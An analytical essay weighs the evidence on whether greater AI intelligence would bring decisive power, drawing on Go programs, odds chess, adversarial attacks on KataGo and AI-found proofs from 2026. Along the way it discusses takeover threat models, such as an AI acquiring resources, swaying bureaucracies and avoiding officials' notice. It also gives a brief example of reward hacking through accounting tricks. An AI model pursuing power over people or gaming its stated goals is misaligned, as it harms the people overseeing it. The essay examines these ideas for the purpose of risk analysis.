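# Why AI risk proponents and skeptics discount each other's evidence on returns to intelligence

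## What the dispute is about, and what it means to discount evidence

Returns to intelligence are the additional real-world power or success that an agent gains from additional cognitive ability while its other resources, such as money, allies and legal standing, stay the same. Their size matters a great deal to the debate over AI risk. Many people who fear that advanced AI could overpower humanity expect very high returns. They think a machine far more intelligent than any person would find ways to control people and resources, and that people would lose if its goals conflicted with theirs. Many skeptics expect greater intelligence to bring power slowly, or only up to a point.

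Nobody has yet observed a machine of that kind, so both sides rely on indirect evidence from game-playing programs, mathematical proofs, gifted people, other animals, present-day AI systems, forecasting contests and experiments on persuasion. Each side also has reasons, here called discounts, for giving much of the other's evidence little weight. How far the evidence can settle the dispute depends on whether the discounts are sound.

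### The two sides

Proponents in this dispute think AI risk is serious partly because much greater intelligence would bring decisive power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is among the best known. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he uses an air conditioner to explain what he means by power. Someone shown the design in 1517 could not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky expects a much more intelligent machine to find solutions that people could not recognize as solutions in advance.

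Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, a California research group that Kokotajlo directs. The group became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents surpass humans at virtually every task within two years (Prospect, *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird*, 2025). Kokotajlo's median date for such AI was then 2028, a year later than in the scenario. In November 2025, he gave 2030 as a median date for strong AGI in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with intellectual opponents (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Strong AGI here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning and adapting, but faster and cheaper.

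Skeptics doubt that greater intelligence alone would bring decisive power. In the essay that Yudkowsky was answering, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that a mind is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, and that "exceptional intelligence does not, on its own, confer you with proportionally exceptional power". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which also appeared in April 2025. They expect AI's effects to be profound but to take decades.

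The label "skeptic" fits some of these people badly. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it in a guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They tell readers not to take them for AI skeptics, and say their view could pass for a skeptical one only in Silicon Valley. The label is also a poor fit for Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed the holes she saw in the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival, and several of them concern returns to intelligence. But she still called the risk "a reasonable concern", though she could not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. So a skeptic about returns to intelligence may be quite worried about AI, and may also expect it to change nearly everything.

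### Headroom, conversion and speed

The claim that greater intelligence brings decisive power combines three others: that performance far above the human level is possible, that such performance converts into power over people and resources, and that all this happens before people and institutions can adapt or respond. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, or accept the first two and reject the third.

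Whether much better performance is possible depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Headroom varies enormously from task to task. Grace notes that tic-tac-toe has none, since good human players already play it perfectly. Long-range weather forecasting may have little, because the atmosphere is chaotic and past a certain horizon no amount of thought helps. She expects plenty of headroom where people use clumsy methods, as with mental arithmetic before calculators, and she guesses there is "a lot" in the domains that would matter in a struggle for control. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks in which AI could leave people as far behind as it has in chess. Alexander and his colleagues reply, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that limits exist but nothing suggests they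 lie at the human level. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility of progress far past that level, but warn that the resulting AI would not be omnipotent.

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on conversion, the step from capability to power. They describe a causal chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can prevent it from giving AI systems more power, for instance by auditing the systems, monitoring them and giving them access only to what a task requires. In their view, proponents have largely given up on preventing this and so put their effort into alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals fit human interests.

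Relatedly, Grace knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually beat an advantage in everything else. Intelligence helps, she grants, but so do money, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy. She argues that what a person can do in a modern society depends heavily on whether others employ, pay or listen to that person, and people may decline to do any of this for a machine. If AI systems do brilliant work and the proceeds go to their owners, the systems may not gain much.

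Proponents answer that intelligence can be used to get the other resources. Yudkowsky asks why a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person could not make a fortune on the stock market, or design its own biological machinery. Alexander and his colleagues suggest that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies into cutting the red tape that slows it down. The phrase "other resources held equal" therefore describes only the starting point of the comparison. Proponents expect the resources not to stay equal for long, and skeptics want to know how the first transfer of resources would happen.

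In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth rates that proponents assume after that. He calculates that machine intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew by 2 percent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI risk, used a model in which growth feeds on itself so strongly that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad objects that research usually yields less over time, because people find the easy ideas first. For example, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator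 in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow effects even if research advanced quickly, because new methods have to become products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to reorganize around them. Factories needed nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign the factories first. Alexander and his colleagues object that the adopters that matter in their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and they think an AI company needs hardly anyone's permission to use its own models for its own research. Genewein and colleagues go through the possible frictions and treat their size as an open research question, which seems right given the evidence either side has offered.

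Separating the claims also shows where the two sides address different questions. Chollet argued that the cleverest humans do not have outsized power, which is a point about conversion. Part of Yudkowsky's answer was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself superhuman Go in three days, which is a point about headroom and the speed of learning. This example weakens the general rule Yudkowsky was targeting, that human limits are the limits of thought. It leaves open whether a machine could become as superhuman at dealing with a government as AlphaGo Zero was at Go.

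### Evidence against a claim, and reasons to ignore evidence for it

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A person updates a belief by multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. Someone who starts at even odds and makes an observation with a ratio of 4 ends at odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the observation, because it was equally likely either way.

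Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to John von Neumann, a mathematician both sides cite. Chollet took the limited worldly power of people like von Neumann as a sign that superhuman AI would have limited power too. Yudkowsky thinks von Neumann would not have looked any more impressive in a world where a vastly larger and faster mind could achieve a great deal. If he is right, von Neumann's career was about equally likely whether returns to intelligence are high or low far above the human range, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

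That argument gives a reason to discount evidence, but it does not support the claim that returns are high. Discounting evidence for a claim differs from offering evidence against it. Suppose a witness says that a suspect was at the scene of a crime. A train ticket that puts the suspect in another city is evidence against the witness's story. Learning that the witness was not wearing their glasses is a reason to ignore the testimony, which leaves the suspect exactly as likely to be guilty as before the witness spoke. Philosophers call the ticket a rebutting defeater and the missing glasses an undercutting one. People in this dispute often treat undercutting defeaters as rebutting ones. It is a mistake to conclude that returns to intelligence are low because games are a poor guide to the world, or that they are high because human beings are too alike to reveal the returns.

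A made-up example shows how much discounting can change the weight of evidence. Suppose an AI wins a difficult game, and the probability of a win was 0.9 if returns to intelligence are high. If returns are low, the probability depends on whether games are informative about the rest of the world. If games are informative, low returns in the world go with low returns in games, and the probability was 0.2. It was 0.9 if games are uninformative, because an AI can then excel at them whatever the returns are elsewhere.

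Suppose Anna is 80 percent sure that games are informative, and Ben is only 10 percent sure. If returns are low, the probability of a win is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34 for Anna and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83 for Ben. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.34, or about 2.6, for Anna and 0.9 / 0.83, or about 1.08, for Ben. If both started at even odds, the win raises Anna's probability that returns are high to 73 percent and Ben's to 52 percent, and neither has made an error of logic.

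More wins do not help much. If games in general are either informative or not, and the wins are otherwise independent, no number of wins can raise Anna's combined ratio above 5 or Ben's above about 1.11. Somebody would first have to convince Ben that games are more likely to be informative than he thinks before wins could change his mind.

Real arguments about the adoption of AI follow the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but conclude that adoption is shallow because this use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Alexander and his colleagues accept the figures but argue that hours are the wrong measure, since an official could take a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side seems to grow more certain of its own reading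 as more evidence on adoption arrives.

They are also unusually open about which evidence should not change people's minds. Their thesis is about how capability turns into impact, so they say that a disappointing new model is no reason to adopt their view and that a new breakthrough is no reason to abandon it. In the terms above, they assign news about capability a likelihood ratio near 1. That is consistent, but it excludes a lot of evidence, so the observations they do accept as tests matter more. For example, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to improve themselves recursively.

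A more pessimistic account would be that evidence is beside the point. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the field into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" according to whether they expect human-level AI to transform society, and trace the disagreement to philosophical assumptions about history and technological change more than to technical facts. There is something in this, particularly where people extrapolate a trend over decades. But the main discounts also rest on factual assumptions, and some of those can be checked:

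- Skeptics discount victories in games because games are closed worlds, with fixed and known rules, a clear score, cheap repetition and no outside interference.
- They can discount mathematical proofs on similar grounds, since a proof needs nobody's cooperation and a computer can check it.
- Proponents discount the modest worldly success of very intelligent people because of range restriction: people differ too little in ability to show what a much larger difference would do.
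- Skeptics discount humanity's dominance over other animals because they credit it to shared and accumulated knowledge more than to individual brains.
- Proponents discount the limited power of current AI systems because these are not yet fully agentic, that is, able to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.
- Proponents can discount a failure to beat the best human forecasters of world events because chance may leave little room for anyone to do better.
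- Skeptics discount experiments in which AI changes people's opinions because agreeing with a chatbot costs the subjects little or nothing.

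## Game-playing AI and the objection that games are closed worlds

### AlphaGo Zero and Yudkowsky's argument

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. That version first learned to imitate human experts, and it trained for several months. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without any human games. DeepMind described it in October 2017 in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

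AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and random moves. For any position, its neural network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. The program used these to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually found a stronger move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network so that its probabilities moved closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better games to learn from.

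After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the 2016 match. A larger copy, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within its first day of training.

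DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours.

Yudkowsky had long held a low opinion of humanity's accumulated skills, and in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* he took the Go result as confirmation. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in AI capability.) Two months later, in his MIRI reply to Chollet, he argued more carefully that no human could have reinvented Go alone and then crushed the world's masters, yet AlphaGo Zero did so in three days. He concluded that the best human performance does not show what the best possible performance is. He saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not surpass the human grasp of scientific reasoning in the same way. He also answered the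 objection that science, unlike Go, cannot be learned by self-play. Human civilization, he argued, did not learn from aliens, so it had taught itself by something like self-play.

Yudkowsky also cited a chess game from the 1990s in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together in an online forum, led by four strong players. Chollet had credited human achievement more to civilization than to individual brains, and Yudkowsky took the game as evidence that people are bad at combining their intelligence.

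He ended by challenging anyone who thinks human limits bound what is possible in science or strategy, but not in Go, to explain the difference. The most natural answer is that games are closed worlds, so results in them count for less as evidence about other domains.

### Five features of a closed world

AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator of Go, which nobody has for a negotiation or a war. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built into the program, and the main item is the rules, which let it work out exactly what position would follow from any sequence of moves. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75 percent chance of winning, the version trained for 40 days was rated 5,185 when it searched ahead and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network ranked highest. The lower rating is slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion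 in 2015. Looking ahead in an exact simulator therefore added more than 2,100 points during play, on top of whatever the simulator had contributed in training.

AlphaGo Zero could also play repeatedly without any harm from losing. It played 4.9 million games in three days, or about nineteen games a second. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many.

In Go, DeepMind made the score unambiguous in training by using stricter rules than people normally use, because the usual ones are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders. Defining an unambiguous score is much harder outside games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, credits reward-driven programs with real discoveries, such as the 37th move of one of AlphaGo's games, which went against centuries of conventional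 wisdom. But it also warns that the same inventiveness can produce solutions that meet the stated goal but defeat its purpose. For example, an AI told to maximize a company's reported profits might find accounting tricks before it found better products.

The games' rules also stayed fixed. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), points out that a network AlphaZero trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well. The general learning method produced skills specific to each game. In politics and business, people can change the rules partway through, sometimes because someone is winning.

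The games also involved no third parties. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the whole position. Nobody watching a game of Go can lend a player extra stones or declare the result void. Much of what Grace and other skeptics say about power concerns outsiders who can add to one side's resources or overturn the outcome.

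### Driving lessons

The best real-world comparison is in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which sets the few hours AlphaZero needed for training against the more than two decades that companies had spent on self-driving cars. The two learning processes look alike, since better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. But a driving mistake can kill someone, so each round of driving could be only somewhat more ambitious than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI has to learn things people do not already know about medicine or society, because that may require experiments on patients or whole economies. They add that much of the knowledge within organizations is not written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

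Alexander and his colleagues reply, in the AI Futures Project essay, that teenagers who practice only now and then still learn to drive within months, and that some of them drive acceptably after just ten to twenty hours. Any limit the world sets on how fast driving can be learned must allow at least that pace. They suspect that AI took so much longer because of poor data efficiency, meaning it learned less from each hour of experience, and they see no reason why future systems should not match or overtake people in this respect.

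The reply is good up to a point. Twenty hours understates the practice involved, because a teenager arrives at the first lesson with some sixteen years' experience of moving objects and other people. Still, the example shows that the two decades depended on the learner and weren't a fixed requirement of driving on roads, so a better learner could take less time.

This reply weakens AlphaGo Zero as evidence. The program learned extremely inefficiently by human standards, which was not a problem because it could play as many games against itself as it needed. If proponents expect AI to master the outside world by learning a great deal from a little experience, a program that needed millions of games is not evidence that AI can do so. They need evidence from systems that learn quickly from few attempts, which the 2017 self-play results do not provide.

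### Headroom in noughts and crosses, chess and Go

A closed world does not always leave room for superhuman performance. Tic-tac-toe has all five features that AlphaGo Zero benefited from, but it has fewer than 6,000 possible positions and no headroom. Chess has the same five features and far too many positions for anyone to check. Human masters turned out to be far from perfect at it, and machines surpassed them. Closedness therefore cannot fully explain what happened in chess and Go, because these games also had a lot of headroom.

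It is hard for players to judge how much better than them it is possible to be. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professional Go players study, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known, even though people had accumulated knowledge of the game over thousands of years and millions of games. Its final rating was about 1,450 points above that of the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. That gap is only a minimum for the room for improvement, since nobody knows what rating a perfect player would reach.

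Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a rare case. They attribute machines' advantage in it to speed, which they say matters little in most work. In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from limits intrinsic to the task, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Faster thinking would help a great deal with chess, but a medical researcher may still have to wait for trial results.

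The Elo figures partly support them. Without rapid search, AlphaGo Zero was no better than a program that had beaten a European champion, and most of its superhuman margin came from the search. But speed cannot fully explain the programs' advantage in Go either. *AI Finds A Way* reports that AI programs changed how experts approach both Go and chess. People can use the new ideas at human speed, so experts had partly lacked knowledge. Self-play supplied that knowledge without any new facts from outside the game.

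This seems to me the part of Yudkowsky's argument that survives best. 

When experts have studied a problem for centuries and stopped finding large improvements, that suggests none remain, but less strongly than it appears to. The objection that games are closed worlds doesn't weaken this point, because Go was just as closed for the people who studied it.

### Chess with missing pieces

An AI in conflict with people would presumably start with less money and legal authority than they have. Ordinary games can't show how far skill makes up for such a disadvantage, because both sides start with equal forces. Odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, is a rough test of this.

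The developers of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero have made versions that specialize in playing at a disadvantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports how these versions did against strong players in Jerusalem in November 2025, in slow games with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. There was prize money, and the organizers took steps to rule out cheating. In 31 games without one of its rooks, the engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2166, and the best was an international master, the title below grandmaster. The engine ran on a home computer and played up to twelve games at once, taking a few seconds or less per move.

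Handicaps can be much larger in fast games. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman describes offering $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games against an engine. The engine started each game without its queen, and the human started without one knight. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, won the prize, finishing 20–14 ahead after losing more games than he won on his first day.

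The results give a rough exchange rate between skill and material:

| Engine's handicap | Human's time | Human rating needed for an even score |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | about 2600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | about 2400 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | about 2000 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | about 2900 |
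| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | about 2600 |

The figures come from Leela Chess Zero's estimates and from its results against players of known strength. The figure for two knights is little more than a guess, because it is based on five games, three of them against children whose ratings probably understated their ability.

The engine's skill makes up for less material when its human opponents have more time to think. When humans started with an extra rook, playing slow games instead of fast ones was worth about 600 rating points to them, compared with the roughly 500 that chess players usually assume. With an extra rook, a grandmaster rated 2600 could expect to beat the engine in a slow game but would have little hope in a fast one.

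Simplicity also helps the human. The Jerusalem players who won did so by steering into simple endgames, while the engine won by keeping positions so complicated that people eventually overlooked something. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a forum post that analyzes games at many handicaps, had played only about fifteen ordinary games of chess, but after about nine attempts beat an engine that was missing both bishops and both knights. The commenter traded pieces until the engine had only a few possible moves, then checked that each was harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give an AI system only the access it needs for its task follows much the same logic.

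According to the forum post, online results probably overstate the engine's strength. People who start winning tend to stop playing or move to a harder setting, and many match the engine's quick pace and play worse than usual. The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems, so its more modest results are more reliable.

Odds chess complicates the common intuition that structural advantages beat intelligence. An extra rook is a winning advantage in theory, and most club players would be surprised to lose with one. But a strong player with enough time can still convert it into a win, so the same data also show that a big enough material advantage beats superhuman skill.

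According to a developer in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a discussion on a chess forum, the team now generates more than 400,000 training games in which a network plays a piece down against another network that imitates human play. The engine therefore learns which difficulties people tend to handle badly. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* believes, with some uncertainty, that until recently the engine got worse when it searched beyond about a thousand continuations, because it found the correct answers to its own best tricks and discarded them. If so, more ordinary search hurt its play, and its success depended on a decent model of human error. Odds chess removes the equal start, but the engine still has a simulator in which it can practice easily, and it also has a simulated human to practice against.

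### Losing to bad Go

Superhuman skill in a closed world can also coexist with serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They won by drawing KataGo into unusual positions where it made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

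*Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of human-machine teams, notes that people can easily beat the attacker that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats people. Go players, human and machine, therefore can't be put in a single order of skill with machines at the top, which a single rating does not show.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of the kind that had caused it trouble. The new versions defended well against the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues adjusted the attacker, and it won 47 percent of its games against one of them. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then tested versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of this defensive training. New attackers beat both versions, and one won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version even when KataGo searched heavily before each move. A human expert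 could again reproduce the attacks.

KataGo, a Go program, gives skeptics some fair support. Go has exact rules and is easy for a program to practice, yet KataGo still had a weakness that retraining aimed at it did not remove. Self-play mostly teaches a program about positions it would reach on its own, and a determined opponent can steer the game into others. An AI system that looked superhuman at strategy in tests might have similar weaknesses, and people might be able to exploit them.

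But finding the weakness required a program that could play unlimited games against KataGo. Human experts used the attack after the program had found it. In a real conflict, people would have this advantage only if they had a copy of the AI system to practice on and the system had not changed since. The example also fits badly with the idea that general skill decides contests, because a poor Go player beat a very good one after extensive practice against that particular opponent.

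### Which features do the work

Fast and safe practice in an accurate simulator seems to matter most of the five features. This combines two features, but they are hard to separate because the simulator makes the practice fast and safe. Such practice allowed AlphaGo Zero to learn in three days despite learning little from each game. Leela learned from it how people go wrong when they are a rook ahead, and a weak player used it to find KataGo's blind spot. Self-driving cars also support this view. The rules of the road change slowly and a car's failures are fairly clear, but practice was slow and dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because driving also involves regulators and other road users.

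The fixed rules of games matter less than they seem to. AlphaZero could not apply its chess skill to Go, but it could learn Go from scratch in a day. A change of rules delays a system by a day or so when practice is easy to get, but becomes a serious obstacle when practice is hard to get.

This kind of learning needs a clear score, but the score doesn't have to come from a game. Mathematics resembles Go in this respect when a computer can check the proof. The objection that games are closed worlds is therefore too coarse a reason to dismiss game results. Those results are informative about other tasks that a computer can simulate or check, and much less informative about tasks where every attempt takes months or needs someone's permission.

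None of these experiments tests whether the absence of third parties matters. The opponent always had to keep playing, and a grandmaster losing to Leela could not call in allies, change the rules or switch off the computer. Skeptics about conversion mostly have such responses in mind, so they can reasonably treat any victory at Go or chess, however one-sided, as almost no evidence (a likelihood ratio close to 1). That is not reasonable for someone who doubts that machines can far exceed the best human experts at difficult intellectual tasks, because Go was one of those tasks.

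Proponents who want to extend results from Go to governments therefore have to argue either that AI will learn from much less practice, as Alexander and his colleagues expect, or that it will have good enough simulators of the world to practice in. Leela's imitation of human players is a small example of such a simulator, and it worked well enough for Leela to beat masters who started a rook ahead. But a chess player has only a few dozen legal moves, and the developers can check their imitation against enormous numbers of recorded games. Developers would have far less data for modeling how a cabinet or a central bank would respond to an AI system's plans, and officials could do things that nobody had thought to include in the model.

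## AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026

An AI system can practice mathematics quickly and with few resources, much as it can practice Go, but the best mathematicians have tried and failed to solve the field's famous open problems. In 2026, AI solved a great many of these problems.

### The results

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models. The company had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and the model had solved or made progress on 372. OpenAI counted 63 percent of these as fully solved, or about 6 percent of all the problems it had set. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the batch that week in *On mass-produced math* (2026). By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. An average result took about three hours of computing, which they very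 roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

In one of the papers, the model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on the center line of a strip. Mathematicians had been able to exclude zeros from only a sliver of the strip until October, when the model excluded them from a quarter of it. The zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value. The October result limits this error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). When x is ten quadrillion, those limits are about 100 trillion and about 100 million.

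Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, the company's AI. Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Independent checks soon confirmed the proof.

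In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. An older estimate points to a similar historical pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, about one conjecture in 300 would be resolved in any six months, and a list of 100 would usually lose none. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its figure, but they would have to be enormous to explain a jump to 32.

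### Is AI mainly good at counterexamples?

A single counterexample refutes a general mathematical claim. Searching for counterexamples is the part of mathematics that most resembles a game, because a program can generate candidates and test them. If AI had succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples, skeptics could attribute its success to fast trial and error.

In August, the mathematician Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved by then, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, had been solved by counterexample. But when djbinder later examined the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's October batch, where 78 of the 372 results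 (21 percent) were counterexamples.

These counts depend on judgments about what qualifies as a counterexample. Gowers gives the example of Ivan Vinogradov, who proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, Vinogradov refuted the claim that the exceptions never stop by finding a number beyond which there are none, but nobody would call his theorem a counterexample. The human results in djbinder's comparison also come from different problems, solved in earlier years. The comparison could therefore miss a slight bias toward counterexamples, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can do little except find them.

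### A clear score and free retries

Skeptics can still discount the results for much the same reason they discount Go. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and the rules of logic do not change between attempts. The website Left to Solve illustrates the resemblance to a game. It lists 57,410 open problems and invites people to have their AI agents try to solve them. Each agent runs on its owner's computer and submits a proof, which a program accepts or rejects.

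The Riemann proof is an extreme case. It still lacked a complete human explanation five days after its release, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Even so, a computer could verify that it was correct without persuading anybody. Very little in politics or business can be settled without people's agreement. A hospital, for example, is unlikely to reorganize around a plan that its own staff cannot follow.

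Only 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a proof checker. Even for those, people had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the original problem, and Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet done so for the whole batch.

The number of retries was also fairly modest. Leech and colleagues think three hours of computing per result rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used before. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent roughly $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. OpenAI may well have trained the model on huge numbers of checkable problems, but it cannot have trained it on solutions to these open problems, because nobody had them. The model also got results in most broad areas of mathematics, whereas a network that AlphaZero trained for chess could not play Go well. So the proofs are better evidence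 than AlphaGo Zero's victories that an AI's skill can carry over to unfamiliar problems.

### No opponent and no complete search

Mathematics is a poor model of conflict because it has no opponent. The attacking programs steered KataGo toward a blind spot, but nobody does this to an AI working on mathematics, so it can prove a great deal despite serious weaknesses. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on more than 90 percent of its problems, and these failures did no harm, whereas an AI system that failed nine times out of ten at gaining influence over officials would probably attract their attention.

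The successes are also more impressive in one respect, because an AI working on an open problem has no opponent whose mistakes it can exploit. Leela's wins at odds chess depended partly on such mistakes by human players.

A Go program chooses among at most 361 points on each turn, whereas a proof can introduce any object or definition at any step and can be any length. A computer could in principle list all possible proofs, shortest first, and eventually reach any proof that exists. But this would take impractically long for most interesting theorems, and the computer would never stop if there were no proof. In one of the October results, the model proved a limit of this kind, showing that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can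 do this for solutions in whole numbers.

An AI therefore has to pick promising ideas from an endless supply, and hard problems often require new ones. It is less clear how new the model's ideas were. In the paper on the zeta function, the model introduced a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) but described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Roman Sauer recognized a favorite technique in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer had used the technique for years but still called the solutions "deeply creative".

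People also chose the problems. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes the new way of doing research, in which someone finds an open problem that a respected mathematician thought worth writing down, gives an AI a link to it, and waits an hour or two. In a September post, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argued that good problems could run short even though the supply of possible problems is infinite, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run out of drinking water. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of pi, but finding it would teach mathematicians nothing. Some of the intelligence behind the 2026 results therefore came from the people who had compiled the list of problems over decades.

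### Overtaking everyone at once

In a footnote to her 2022 essay, Grace described how an AI might overtake all of humanity at mathematics in a single step. Suppose several people can solve level 9 problems, but nobody can solve a level 10 problem. Then human society as a whole cannot solve one either. The first AI that can would surpass all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best mathematician.

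Grace presented this as an exception, arguing that most large achievements need many people, so being somewhat cleverer than any one of them does not help much. The Manhattan Project, for example, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help.

The Riemann hypothesis fits the footnote well, since a lack of interest cannot explain why it stayed open for 167 years. But Alpöge and Claude found the first solution together, so it does not show that the AI alone was above level 9. Elsewhere in the essay, Grace argues that an AI working alone should be compared with people who have AI tools, as Alpöge did.

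Many of the other results may not have been level 10. People raised the same objection earlier in the year, when AI began solving problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because perhaps nobody had tried very hard to solve them. A strong mathematician with a few free years could probably have solved some of the 372. In those cases, the AI contributed speed and sustained effort more than greater ability.

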